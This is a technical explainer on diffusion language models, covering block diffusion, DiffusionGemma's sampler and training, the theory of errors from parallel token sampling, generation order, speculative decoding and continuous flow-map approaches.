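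Block diffusion changes the factorisation and the attention pattern as well. It applies the chain rule to blocks instead of single tokens:

p(text) = p(block 1) · p(block 2 | block 1) · p(block 3 | blocks 1 and 2) · …

The model generates each block by diffusion. Tokens in a finished block attend either to their own block and earlier ones or only to earlier tokens. Because they never attend to later blocks, their keys and values stay valid, and the program can store them. The text's length doesn't have to be set in advance, because the program keeps adding blocks until one contains an end token.

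With blocks of one token, this is ordinary autoregressive generation, and with a single block for the whole text it is pure diffusion. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 16 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for the LLaDA family and 256 for DiffusionGemma, and say that developers often choose the size that makes the best use of the chip. Larger blocks allow more tokens per pass and leave more of the text open to revision, since the program cannot change a block once it has moved on. Two recent methods, Edit Flows and FlexMDM, vary the text's length in a different way, by letting the model insert and delete tokens.

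### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, which Kuleshov and colleagues call Gemma Diffusion, combines uniform diffusion with blocks. Its developers built it from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model (Google DeepMind, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). Both are mixture-of-experts models. Each expert layer contains 128 small subnetworks, and every token passes through eight of them plus one that all tokens share, so only about 3.8 billion of the 25.2 billion parameters are active for each token.

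The network runs in two modes. As an encoder, it processes the prompt with causal attention and stores the keys and values in a cache. As a decoder, it works on a canvas of 256 tokens, which are random at the start. Every position attends to the whole canvas and to the cache. When the canvas is finished, the program runs it through the encoder once, adds its keys and values to the cache and starts the next canvas.

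Older encoder-decoder transformers, such as Google's T5, do the reverse, with two-way attention in the encoder and causal attention in the decoder. A causal encoder uses less context, but its cache stays valid as text is added. Kuleshov and colleagues describe the decoders in recent diffusion models as lightweight, but DiffusionGemma's encoder and decoder share weights, so each denoising step runs the full network.

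Normally, most of what the network works out in one step is lost before the next. Suppose it gives "nine" a probability of 0.5 and "ten" 0.4 at some position, and the program rejects both as too uncertain. The program puts a random token there, and the sequence keeps no record of the two likely candidates. To keep this information, self-conditioning averages the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, passes the result through a small extra network and feeds it into the next step. In this example, the average consists mostly of the vectors for "nine" and "ten". The extra network has 7.8 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the total.

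In each step, the sampler draws a token for every position and calculates the entropy of each prediction, which is zero when the prediction is certain and grows with uncertainty. It accepts tokens in order of increasing entropy as long as the entropies of those already accepted add up to no more than 0.1, so it always accepts at least one. It fills all other positions with new random tokens. The next step repeats the test on the entire canvas, so the sampler can still reject a token it accepted earlier.

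This limit is strict. If every prediction gave one token a probability of 0.99 and one other token 0.01, each prediction would have an entropy of 0.056, and the sampler would accept only two tokens. If the probabilities were 0.9999 and 0.0001, it would accept 98. The limit is meant to bound how strongly the accepted tokens can depend on one another, since the sampler chooses them separately.

The sampler calculates these entropies after sharpening the probabilities with a temperature, which starts at 0.8 and would fall to about 0.4 if the canvas used all 48 permitted steps. Most canvases finish much earlier. The average is about 12 steps, and after 12 steps the temperature has fallen only to 0.71.

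Adaptive stopping lets a canvas finish early. The program stops when the average entropy across the canvas is at most 0.005 and the most probable token at every position is the same as in the previous step. It then outputs those tokens. With the model's reasoning mode on, a canvas took an average of 9.1 steps on school-level maths problems and 17.1 on competitive programming problems.

In an example from Google DeepMind, two models were asked to give the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² before their reasoning. The original Gemma 4 began with −1, worked through the calculation, got −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma's leading answer was also −1 in the first step, but it changed to −15 in the next and then to −25, while the reasoning took shape further along the same canvas. The whole process took five steps. A plain masked model couldn't have replaced the −1 after committing to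 it. This is a single example chosen by the developers, so it doesn't show how often such revisions happen.

### Turning Gemma 4 into a diffusion model

Gemma 4 could not denoise text without further training. Converting it into a diffusion model took two stages and less than 10 per cent of the number of tokens used to train it originally.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The program takes a 256-token block from a training text, draws a noise level t and replaces each token with a random one with probability t. The network receives this damaged block along with the prompt and the correct earlier blocks. This is teacher forcing applied to blocks instead of tokens. The loss is the cross-entropy averaged over all 256 positions. Because it lacks the weighting used in the masked loss, it no longer gives a bound on the probability of the text, although predicting the true probabilities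 still minimizes it. A moderate amount of this training was enough for direct answers. Long reasoning took much more, because the model at first tended to repeat words or return to the same steps.

After the first stage, the model wrote well with up to 192 steps per canvas but badly with 48. It would begin a sound argument and then repeat the same token. Repetition is easy to predict, so the entropy of the network's predictions collapsed. Adaptive stopping uses low entropy as a measure of confidence, so it ended the process early, as if the canvas were finished.

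The second stage aims to improve both quality and speed. The model first generates reference denoising sequences with many steps. Google DeepMind then trains it on a joint objective that combines reinforcement learning, for better answers, with distillation, which teaches the model to reach the result of a long process in fewer steps. As the model becomes more confident, adaptive stopping ends the reference sequences sooner, so they get shorter during training. On two difficult benchmarks, the average number of finished tokens per forward pass rose from 5 to nearly 20. The outputs also shrank by almost half, which saves time but loses some of the benefit of extended reasoning. The model still stutters occasionally.

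The finished weights still work in the original Gemma 4 architecture, where they generate one token at a time with causal attention. In that mode, the model scores between its diffusion mode and the original Gemma 4 on most benchmarks.

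## What goes wrong when several tokens are chosen at once?

In the two-city example, "San Diego" and "New York" are equally likely endings. If a masked diffusion model fills both blanks in one step, it draws each token independently, so each of the four combinations appears a quarter of the time, and half of the texts end in "San York" or "New Diego". More training wouldn't help, because even a perfect network gives both candidates for each blank a probability of 0.5.

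The mistake comes from conditional independence, the assumption that tokens chosen in the same step do not depend on one another given the current sequence. A separate list of probabilities for each blank cannot show that "San" goes with "Diego".

### The size of the error

The true distribution gives "San Diego" a probability of 0.5, a loss of one bit, while independent sampling gives it 0.25, a loss of two bits. The same holds for "New York", so independent sampling adds one bit to the average loss. This average extra loss is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here it equals the mutual information between the two blanks, or how much learning one token reduces the uncertainty about the other.

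Total correlation extends mutual information to any number of tokens:

C = H(x₁) + … + H(xₙ) − H(x₁, …, xₙ)

H stands for entropy. The formula adds up the uncertainty of each token and subtracts the uncertainty of the whole text, which is smaller than that sum when the tokens constrain one another. For the two cities, it gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. No program that draws all its tokens independently in one step can have a smaller KL error than C. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) proves that with several steps, the minimum error is the sum of the average total correlations within each step, given the tokens already in place. With one token per step, every term in this sum is zero.

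Kang and colleagues also analysed simple operations on lists. The table applies their analysis to ten items and shows how often sampling from a perfect network would produce a valid list.

| Task | Total correlation | All at once | Two per step | One per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 0 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Replace one item, chosen at random | 1.37 bits | 38.7% | 81.2% | 100% |
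| Shuffle the list | 11.43 bits | 0.04% | 24.6% | 100% |

As lists get longer, the total correlation of the random replacement task levels off at 1.44 bits, while the shuffling task's grows without limit. Shuffling 100 items with two chosen per step succeeds only about 8 per cent of the time. When LLaDA 1.5 was fine-tuned on both tasks, its accuracy followed the predicted pattern.

Always taking the most probable token does not reliably solve the problem. In the earlier four-city example, "San" is the most probable first token and "York" the most probable second token, so greedy decoding of both tokens in one step always writes "San York".

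### How many steps are enough?

Choosing one token per step removes the error but also the speed advantage. Several theorems address intermediate numbers of tokens per step. Most concern masked diffusion with positions filled in random order, and either treat the network's own errors separately or assume there are none.

Li and Cai (2025), in *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models*, allow any distribution of texts and any schedule fixed in advance. For a text of L tokens, they prove that

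KL error ≤ (s − 1)/L × the sum, over all tokens, of the mutual information between that token and the rest + training error

where s is the largest number of tokens filled in one step, rounded up to a power of two. If the steps are about equal in size, doubling their number roughly halves the part of the bound that comes from parallel sampling. Li and Cai also construct schedules whose error matches a refined version of this formula up to a constant factor, so the rate cannot be much better in general. The lower bound doesn't hold for every schedule. One large first step followed by single tokens can have a tiny error, though it also saves few steps.

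Suppose each token in a 1,000-token text shares three bits of information with the rest. If a model generates eight tokens per step, and so takes 125 steps, its error for the whole text is at most 7/1,000 × 3,000 = 21 bits, ignoring training error. That is only 0.021 bits per token, which would raise perplexity by about 1.5 per cent. But an error of D bits guarantees only that at least a share 2⁻ᴰ of the generated texts are possible under the true distribution, which for 21 bits is about one text in two million. The actual share may be far higher, but almost perfect perplexity doesn't ensure it.

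In *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) prove results on both sides of this gap. They use perplexity as the token error rate. For an n-gram language, in which each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it, they show that after on the order of (n − 1)/εⁿ steps, the logarithm of perplexity exceeds its minimum by at most 4ε log V plus the network's own error, where V is the vocabulary size. For long enough texts, the number of steps does not depend on length.

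Their sequence error rate is the probability of generating a text that the true language would never produce. They construct a source with 16 symbols and hidden states for which this rate exceeds one half unless the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the text. This holds for any masking schedule, even when the network's predictions are nearly exact. This source is a worst case, and the list-copying task shows that other sources need only one step.

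Li and Cai point out that the positive result's guarantee can become empty because the number of steps it requires rises so quickly with n. The guarantee is better than picking every token uniformly at random only if ε is below one quarter, so for n = 5 it already needs on the order of 4 × 4⁵ = 4,096 steps. Li and Cai's bound implies that the error per token falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, whatever n is.

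Experiments by Feng and colleagues show the same split between fluency and correctness. On artificial languages with texts of up to 512 tokens, a masked model matched an autoregressive model's perplexity in about 64 steps, but it still produced more invalid sequences than the autoregressive model even with 2,048 steps. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems, the accuracy of a 1.1-billion-parameter masked model fell sharply when it used fewer steps than there were tokens in the answer. The maths result is weaker evidence about the theorem, because a wrong answer can have causes other than clashing tokens.

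Mutual information can also make a text look harder to generate than it is. Suppose 1,000 positions all repeat a single coin toss. Each token shares one bit with the rest, so the sum in the formula is 1,000 bits, but a program can generate the text in two steps by choosing one token and then filling in the other 999. If the 1,000 tosses are instead random except that the number of heads must be even, the sum is again 1,000 bits and two steps are again enough, but the program has to fill in 999 tokens first and then the last one.

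*Optimal inference schedules for masked diffusion models* (Chen, Cong and Li, 2025) uses two quantities that distinguish these cases. Total correlation is 999 bits for the repeated toss and one bit for the even number of heads. Dual total correlation, which is the entropy of the whole text minus the sum of each token's entropy given all the others, is one bit for the repeated toss and 999 bits for the even number of heads. Given a rough estimate of the smaller quantity, a schedule for a text of n tokens needs a number of steps that grows roughly as that quantity times log n, divided by the allowed error.

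However, the program needs the estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that no single method can always succeed in far fewer than n steps, even if it adapts to the network's predictions as it goes. Their proof uses texts with hidden constraints that don't affect any single prediction until exactly the right number of tokens is visible. Ordinary language is surely easier than these texts, but any guarantee of speed has to assume something about the text.

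### When confidence is a good guide

With a confidence threshold of 0.8, neither "San" nor "New" qualifies, so the program fills just one blank, and the other blank becomes certain on the next pass. When the program shuffles a list, every remaining item is equally likely at each position, so with a threshold above 0.5 it also picks one token per step and produces a valid list.

The random replacement task shows how a threshold fails. In a list of 20 items, each item stays unchanged with a probability of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.9, greedy decoding accepts all 20 original items at once and replaces none, which breaks the instruction even though each prediction is well calibrated. Kang and colleagues show that the threshold must be at least (n − 1)/n for a list of n items, so a threshold that works for short lists fails for longer ones.

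Adding up entropies works better here. The joint entropy of a set of tokens is at least the entropy of its most uncertain member, so the set's total correlation is at most the sum of the separate entropies minus the largest one. Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025) limit this quantity at each step in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, and DiffusionGemma's sampler applies the same test with a limit of 0.1 nats. In the 20-item list, each prediction has an entropy of about 0.2 nats, so the sampler would accept one token at a time.

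But a limit on each step doesn't keep the total error small, because the errors of all the steps add up. Cai and Li (2026), in *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models under Random Ordering*, prove a guarantee for a version that goes through the blanks in random order and ends each step once the summed entropy exceeds a limit. With a perfect network, the expected number of steps is at most

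4(H/ε + 1)(log₂ L + 1) + 1

where H is the entropy of the whole text and ε is the allowed KL error. The method doesn't need to know H in advance. The bound is demanding, though. For 1,000 tokens and an error of one nat, it falls below 1,000 steps only if the whole text has less than about 22 nats of entropy, or 0.022 per token. That might fit an answer that the prompt almost completely determines, but not a story. Since it is an upper bound, the method may do much better in practice.

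Real samplers usually fill the blanks with the lowest entropy first. Cai and Li show that the guarantee doesn't carry over to this order. They construct distributions for which it takes many steps and still has an error proportional to H.

Bansal, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Walk fast but be careful*, use paths through graphs to show how choosing several tokens at once can fail. Each point on a path is a token. In one graph, every path starts at the same point and then follows one of several separate chains. A sampler that fills the two lowest-entropy positions per step first fills the starting point, which is certain, and one point on a chain. That point determines the rest of the path, so the sampler always succeeds. A sampler that fills two random positions per step often draws points from two different chains. With ten chains of nine points each, it succeeds only 28 per cent of the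 time.

In another graph, fixed points alternate with short corridors, and each corridor offers several two-point routes. The lowest-entropy sampler fills all the fixed points first, which leaves only corridor points. It is then likely to fill both points of some corridor in the same step, with a high risk of mixing two routes. A sampler that fills points in random order rarely does this, because its choices are spread among the fixed points as well. For long paths, its success rate is higher by at least two thirds. A sentence that lists many cities with two-word names could cause the same problem, because only the parts of those names are left once the easy words are filled in.

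Both results assume perfect predictions, so the difference comes entirely from which tokens the sampler chooses together. When Bansal and colleagues trained real networks on such walks, choosing dependent tokens together caused about ten times as much error as imperfect predictions did. They also propose filling the middle of a gap first and then working on both sides in parallel. If each point depends only on its immediate neighbours, this method is exact, and the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the length. The guarantee doesn't apply to language, which has longer-range dependence, but the method also did well on text and code.

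Ranking tokens by confidence can cause a related problem in language models. *SetCommit* (2026) reports that the chosen positions tend to cluster in short spans, where predictions may still depend strongly on nearby blanks.

Confidence is also a less reliable sign of correctness when the network lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested whether DiffusionGemma's answers were more often correct when it accepted their tokens at lower entropy, meaning with more confidence. A correct answer had lower entropy than a wrong one in about 75 per cent of comparisons on maths problems, but in only 47 per cent on factual questions, which is no better than chance. Both figures are rough because there were only 24 wrong maths answers and nine wrong factual ones.

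### Why is the order still mostly left to right?

A decoder that chooses positions by confidence can fill them in any order, but it often stays close to left-to-right. In *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) measure this with ARness, the share of tokens placed in the leftmost remaining blank. Strict left-to-right decoding scores 1. A decoder that fills four positions in the order first, second, fourth, third scores 0.75, because only the fourth position was filled while a blank remained to its left.

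Under confidence-based decoding, LLaDA-8B had an ARness of 0.73, and Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model, had 0.92. Fast-dLLM, a method for faster decoding, raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.94. Further training on long chains of thought also raised ARness, from 0.73 to 0.81 for LLaDA and from 0.92 to 0.93 for Dream. Decoding in random order brought ARness close to zero, but accuracy on maths problems fell sharply.

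Li and colleagues argue that sequential training data is a primary cause. They split texts into segments and used an autoregressive model to measure how much earlier segments helped predict each later one. The effect was large in both web text and worked maths solutions, and in the solutions it grew as the reasoning went on.

This measurement shows that segments depend on each other, but not that they have to be written in one direction. On average, and with a perfect scoring model, it is a form of mutual information, which is the same in both directions. A model could also prefer left to right because the prompt is on the left. If tokens depend mostly on their neighbours, the blank next to the prompt is usually the easiest to predict, even in data that has no preferred direction.

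Other factors also lead the two models to favour this order. Dream started from an autoregressive model's weights. LLaDA did not, but the researchers made it decode in blocks from left to right because fully random filling badly damaged its maths answers, so some of LLaDA's 0.73 comes from the decoder. The chain-of-thought result is better evidence because it compares each model with itself, but the effect on Dream was tiny, perhaps because its score had little room to rise.

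Their remedy, NAP (Non-Autoregressive Parallel DLMs), changes both data and decoding. A stronger model writes several independent solutions to each problem, and each training example places them side by side, followed by a summary with the correct answer. During generation, the program must advance every solution at each step. The researchers fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on about 103,000 such examples and compared them with versions trained on the same solutions in ordinary sequential form. The table shows Dream's accuracy on GSM8K with 1,024 tokens of output.

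| Training data | Decoding | 256 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential solutions | Standard | 46.5% | 78.0% |
| Parallel solutions | By confidence | 57.4% | 85.1% |
| Parallel solutions | Forced parallel | 60.9% | 83.6% |

The new data clearly helped, even with ordinary confidence-based decoding. But much of the gain also appears when the model chooses only one token per step. One likely reason is that the summary can compare several attempts. With one solution instead of three, NAP's version of Dream scored 75.4 per cent, below the model trained on sequential data. At four tokens per step, NAP still lost more than 20 points, and on LLaDA its lead over sequential training was only two points.

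These results support the claim that training data affects how well a model works with parallel decoding. They don't establish that sequential data causes the left-to-right order, because NAP's less sequential order comes partly from its decoder, which forces the solutions to advance together. A proper test would train the same model from scratch on data with different dependence structures and use the same decoder for each. Li and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and say that removing the bottleneck may require pretraining on such data.

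The order also changes with the task, even within one model. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA2-flash, a 100-billion-parameter model, on a wide range of benchmarks. They measured order with Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs finalised in reading order minus the share finalised in reverse. Within blocks, τ was above 0.8 for maths, reasoning and code, and lower for language understanding and agent tasks. It dropped in the last block because the model tended to place the end token first, then fill in the text before it. On Sudoku puzzles, the model tended to fill in the easier parts first.

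The tokens that LLaDA2-flash most often finalised together were line breaks, punctuation, formatting symbols and stock phrases. This fits the theory, since the context already determines most of these tokens and their total correlation is close to zero. The model also finalised more tokens per step in correct answers than in wrong ones. Easy problems would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that parallel decoding made the answers correct.

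DiffusionGemma is less sequential. Asaria and colleagues recorded when its sampler first accepted each token in 600 outputs. The correlation between a token's position and when it was accepted (Kendall's τ, adjusted for ties) was between 0.43 and 0.60 for maths, code, facts and open-ended answers. For JSON, a structured data format, it was −0.04, which means there was almost no preferred order. In maths, code and open-ended answers, the sampler accepted about 13 to 26 tokens at a time, and the order within each group is undefined. When the researchers grouped the tokens in maths answers into stretches of 64, the correlation rose to 0.91, so the model moves broadly from left to right but fills in each region out of order.

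In 380 of the 600 outputs, the sampler accepted at least one token and later rejected it. Asaria and colleagues describe these positions as returning to a mask, but DiffusionGemma uses uniform diffusion, so they return to random tokens. Padding at the end of the canvas can distort the measurement because the model accepts it early. With the padding included, the correlation was about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards.

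These results count against a simple version of the training-data explanation. DiffusionGemma started as an autoregressive model, yet it accepts many tokens at once and uses almost no fixed order for JSON. Its later training for speed may have made the order less fixed. The difference between JSON and maths within one model also suggests that the order is affected by dependencies in the text being written.

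The hardest tokens still limit the speed of generation. Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026) found in *Blurring the Block Boundaries* that DiffusionGemma accepts few tokens per step near the start and end of each block. On a set of programming problems, these stretches took 40 per cent of the steps but produced 17 per cent of the tokens.

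## Can tokens generated together be made to agree?

A masked diffusion model can write "San York" because it draws each token from a separate list of probabilities after the network has finished running. A program can repair such clashes by checking the tokens with an autoregressive model and replacing any that don't fit. It can also prevent them by drawing random numbers first and feeding them into the network, so that every token depends on the same numbers. Speculative decoding uses checking, flow maps use shared random numbers, and Parallel Language Models, a design from October 2026, use both.

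### Drafting and checking

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large target model checks them all in one forward pass, just as it scores a whole text in training. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) showed how to do this without changing the distribution of the target model's output.

Write q(x) for the draft model's probability of a token x, and p(x) for the target model's. The program draws x from q and accepts it with probability

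min(1, p(x)/q(x))

If speculative decoding rejects a drafted token, it draws a replacement from max(0, p(x) − q(x)), rescaled to sum to one, where p and q are the target and draft models' probabilities. It then discards the drafted tokens that follow. If it accepts every drafted token, it draws one extra token from the target model's next prediction. Each pass of the target model therefore produces at least one token.

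The output keeps the distribution p because a token x can be produced in two ways, whose probabilities add up to p(x). The first is to draft x and accept it, which has probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), or the smaller of p(x) and q(x). The second is to reject a draft and then draw x as the replacement. Let r be the total probability of a rejection. The quantities max(0, p(x) − q(x)) also add up to r over all tokens, so rescaling them means dividing by r. The second way therefore has probability r × max(0, p(x) − q(x))/r, which simplifies to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding this to the smaller of p(x) and q(x) gives p(x).

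Suppose the target model gives "San" and "New" 0.5 each, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The program accepts a drafted "San" with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so "San" comes out half the time. It always accepts a drafted "New" and replaces every rejected "San" with "New", so "New" comes out with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the draft continues "San York", the program replaces "York" with "Diego", because the target model gives "York" a probability of zero after "San". A poor draft model can't make the output less accurate, though it does slow generation.

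If the program accepts each draft with probability 0.8, independently of the others, four drafts give an average of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.36

tokens per pass of the target model. Even an unlimited number of drafts would give only five, because the program has to stop at the first rejection.

The target model processes five positions to produce those 3.36 tokens, so it does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as usual. Generation is still faster when the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, because the chip fetches them once per pass, however many tokens the pass produces. Leviathan and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter translation model with a 77-million-parameter draft model, one sentence at a time. The translation model ran 2.6 times as fast with ordinary sampling and 3.4 times as fast with greedy decoding. An 800-million-parameter draft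 model had more of its tokens accepted, but the speedup with sampling was only 1.4 times because drafting took longer. Even a table of word pairs, which proposes each token from the one before it, gave a speedup of 1.25 times.

An autoregressive factorisation therefore allows more than one token per pass. The chain rule determines the distribution to sample from, but the number of passes depends on the decoding procedure.

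### Better drafts

A draft model that writes one token at a time has the same bottleneck as the target model, on a smaller scale. Multi-token prediction avoids a separate draft model by training the main model to predict several future positions as well as the next one. DeepSeek-V3, a large autoregressive model, uses it. Medusa adds several prediction heads (small output layers) to an existing model. A head that predicts two tokens ahead does so before the token in between has been chosen, so separate heads can also propose "San York", which the target model then rejects.

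EAGLE-3 gives a small draft model access to the target model's internal vectors, but still drafts one token at a time. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) replaces this drafter with a block diffusion model that takes one known token followed by 15 blanks and fills all the blanks in one pass. Each of the drafter's five layers also receives information from the target model's internal vectors through its keys and values. Without that information, a five-layer drafter was only 2 to 3 times faster than ordinary decoding. In training, errors near the start of the block count for more, because a rejected token makes every drafted token after it useless.

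The table shows speedups over ordinary generation for Qwen3-8B, an autoregressive model.

| Benchmark | EAGLE-3, greedy | DFlash, greedy | EAGLE-3, sampled | DFlash, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 2.23 | 5.15 | 2.07 | 4.67 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 2.05 | 6.08 | 1.94 | 4.84 |
| AIME 2025 (contest maths) | 2.05 | 5.62 | 1.84 | 3.57 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.17 | 5.14 | 2.05 | 4.32 |

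DFlash loses more speed than EAGLE-3 when the program samples instead of decoding greedily. On the AIME problems, its speedup falls by 36 per cent, against 10 per cent for EAGLE-3. This fits the independence error, because sampling allows more plausible options at each position and DFlash picks each token independently of the others, while EAGLE-3 conditions each drafted token on the previous ones. DFlash is still much faster than EAGLE-3 in every row.

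Greedy decoding uses a simpler check. The program accepts a drafted token only if it matches the target model's most probable token, as explained in *DynaDFlash* (2026), a follow-up that adjusts how the drafter uses the target model's vectors.

### One network, three modes

The same network can also draft and check. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of NVIDIA models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters that can generate text in three ways. In autoregressive mode, the network uses causal attention and writes one token per pass. In diffusion mode, it attends in both directions within a block and accepts predictions above a confidence threshold. In self-speculation mode, it drafts a block by diffusion, then checks the draft with causal attention.

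The researchers started from Ministral 3, a family of autoregressive models, and trained it on another trillion tokens with next-token prediction alone. They then trained it on 300 billion tokens with the next-token loss plus 0.3 times the diffusion loss. The two objectives seem to help each other, or at least not to conflict. In a smaller test, adding the next-token loss raised the diffusion mode's average score on code and maths from 62.80 to 70.28 per cent. Adding the diffusion loss left the autoregressive mode's average almost unchanged, although its instruction-following score fell by three points.

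The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's results over ten benchmarks. Qwen3-8B scored 62.75 per cent on the same set.

| Mode | Average accuracy | Reported tokens per forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 63.61% | 1 |
| Diffusion | 63.18% | 2.57 |
| Self-speculation, two passes per cycle | 62.81% | 5.99 |
| Self-speculation, one pass per cycle | 64.04% | 6.38 |

The figure of 5.99 appears to count a draft and its check as one pass, though the network runs twice. Fu and colleagues report both counts on SPEED-Bench, a collection of prompts for testing speculative decoding. The model accepts 6.82 tokens per cycle of drafting and checking, or 3.41 per pass. The one-pass version drafts and checks at the same time by preparing a new draft for every point at which the current one might fail. The number of positions it processes therefore grows with the square of the draft length,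 and it ran more slowly than the two-pass version.

The comparison with other drafters needs the same caution. On SPEED-Bench, EAGLE-3 averaged 2.75 tokens per cycle and a model with multi-token prediction averaged 4.24, compared with 6.82 for self-speculation. But their cycles need only one pass of the full network plus some small drafting steps, and the two methods ran on different base models. Timing is more informative: with one user on a GB200, a recent NVIDIA chip, self-speculation was 2.4 times as fast as Qwen3-8B with EAGLE-3. Fu and colleagues don't report this timing for multi-token prediction.

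They also estimated how much faster the diffusion mode could get with a perfect rule for accepting tokens. They had the model fill each 32-token block one token at a time, always choosing its most confident prediction, and recorded the resulting text. They then searched for the fewest passes that would reproduce that text. At each pass, a program with access to the recorded text looked for the largest set of correct predictions it could accept and still end up with exactly the same text.

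This program accepted an average of 7.60 tokens per step over 713 prompts, ranging from 3.49 for role play to 11.26 for multilingual text. Including the extra passes that update the cache lowers the average to 6.02 tokens per pass, 76.5 per cent more than the 3.41 of self-speculation. The usual confidence threshold gives about 3.

A real program could not reach this ceiling, because it wouldn't have the answer in advance. A program with the answer accepts a correct prediction even if its probability is only 0.3, while a cautious program without the answer would not. Blocks of 32 tokens also gave lower accuracy than blocks of eight, 61.81 per cent against 65.43, and the ceiling for blocks of eight was 4.17 tokens per step. Fu and colleagues still achieved some of the possible gain by training a small network to predict which tokens were correct, which raised the number of tokens per pass by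 a factor of 1.3 at the same accuracy.

### Starting from shared noise

Continuous diffusion can make tokens agree without an autoregressive check. It works on embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. The model starts from pure noise at every position, removes the noise over many steps, and converts the final vectors into tokens.

The simplest embedding has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token itself and 0 everywhere else. Researchers can also take embeddings from a model such as BERT or train them along with the network. Sander Dieleman explains in *Continuous diffusion language models* that training embeddings with the network needs safeguards. The network could reduce its error by giving every token the same vector, so the loss may need an extra term or constraint to prevent this. The vectors can also grow without limit unless developers force them all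 to have the same length.

The noise schedule matters more for text than for images because a token's identity disappears over a narrow range of noise levels. In a one-hot embedding, each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens is a vector with a 1 in its own entry and 0s elsewhere. If the noise added to each entry has a standard deviation of 0.1, the correct token at a single position, considered without its context, almost always still has the largest entry. At 0.5, it does less than 2 per cent of the time. The network learns little from training at much lower or higher noise levels. CDCD, a 2022 model that Dieleman worked on, adjusts the schedule during training so that each step resolves about the same amount of uncertainty.

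A simplified version of the two-city example shows how noise can carry a correlation. At the first position, +1 stands for "San" and −1 for "New". At the second, +1 stands for "Diego" and −1 for "York". The program starts with a random number at each position, say 0.9 and −0.4. Pure noise contains no information about which city to write, so the network's best estimate at both positions is 0, halfway between the two options. If the program jumped straight to that estimate, it would produce neither city.

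With many small steps and no further randomness, the two numbers influence each other along the way. The standard method, which mixes data and noise in a straight line, ends at "San Diego" if the two starting numbers add up to more than zero and at "New York" if they add up to less. Here they add up to 0.5, so the program writes "San Diego", although the −0.4 alone favoured "York". Over many runs, the program writes each city half the time and never writes "San York".

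A flow map is a network trained to jump from the start of such a path to its end. In one pass, it could turn the noise values 0.9 and −0.4 into "San Diego", because the output at each position depends on the noise at both positions. A masked model has no such noise to use in its first step, because its input is always the same row of blanks.

A flow map can in theory capture every correlation, but Dieleman says that one-step generation is hard because actual networks have limited capacity. Even in the two-city example, the output has to switch abruptly when the sum crosses zero. A flow map for real text would need an enormous number of such switches, all computed in one pass.

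Continuous diffusion for text began in 2022 with Diffusion-LM, and several similar models appeared within months. After 2023, almost all new work used masks or random tokens instead, perhaps partly because an early continuous model needed far more training compute than an autoregressive one. Hybrids of the two approaches appeared in 2025. Purely continuous models returned in early 2026 with three closely related papers, *Categorical Flow Maps*, *Flow Map Language Models* and *Discrete Flow Maps*. All three use the simplest embedding and a cross-entropy loss. Dieleman thinks continuous diffusion revived mainly because it is relatively easy to compress into a few steps.

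Other models followed in the spring. LangFlow builds on CDCD and trains its embeddings together with the network. ELF mainly uses fixed embeddings from a trained model, in which the vector for a word also reflects the words around it. RePlaid updates Plaid, the 2023 model behind the discouraging efficiency result, with techniques from recent discrete models. LangFlow's title describes continuous diffusion as a rival to discrete diffusion, and RePlaid's title describes it as a method that "scales competitively". Both claims compare continuous diffusion with other diffusion models, so they don't show that it has caught up with next-token prediction.

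The usual test of quality is also weak. Many diffusion models can't easily compute the probability of a text, so researchers use an autoregressive model to score the samples. A sampler can improve this score by producing more predictable, less varied text. Reporting the variety of the samples helps, but Dieleman cites work by Franca and Tong showing that the score can mislead even when two models have the same measured variety. For now, the argument for one-step flow maps is based more on how they work than on measured results.

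### Random codes for an autoregressive model

Shared random numbers also work without continuous diffusion. To sample a token, a program can divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities, draw a random number and choose the token whose interval contains it. If the program draws one number for each future position in advance, those numbers determine the whole continuation. In the two-city example, a first number below 0.5 selects "San", so the second token must be "Diego". A network that receives both numbers can compute both tokens at once.

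Draxler, Will and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* that a single pass of such a network can represent any dependence between tokens. They trained it mainly to imitate an existing autoregressive model, and generation became 2.4 times as fast. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same group, trains the parallel model directly on text.

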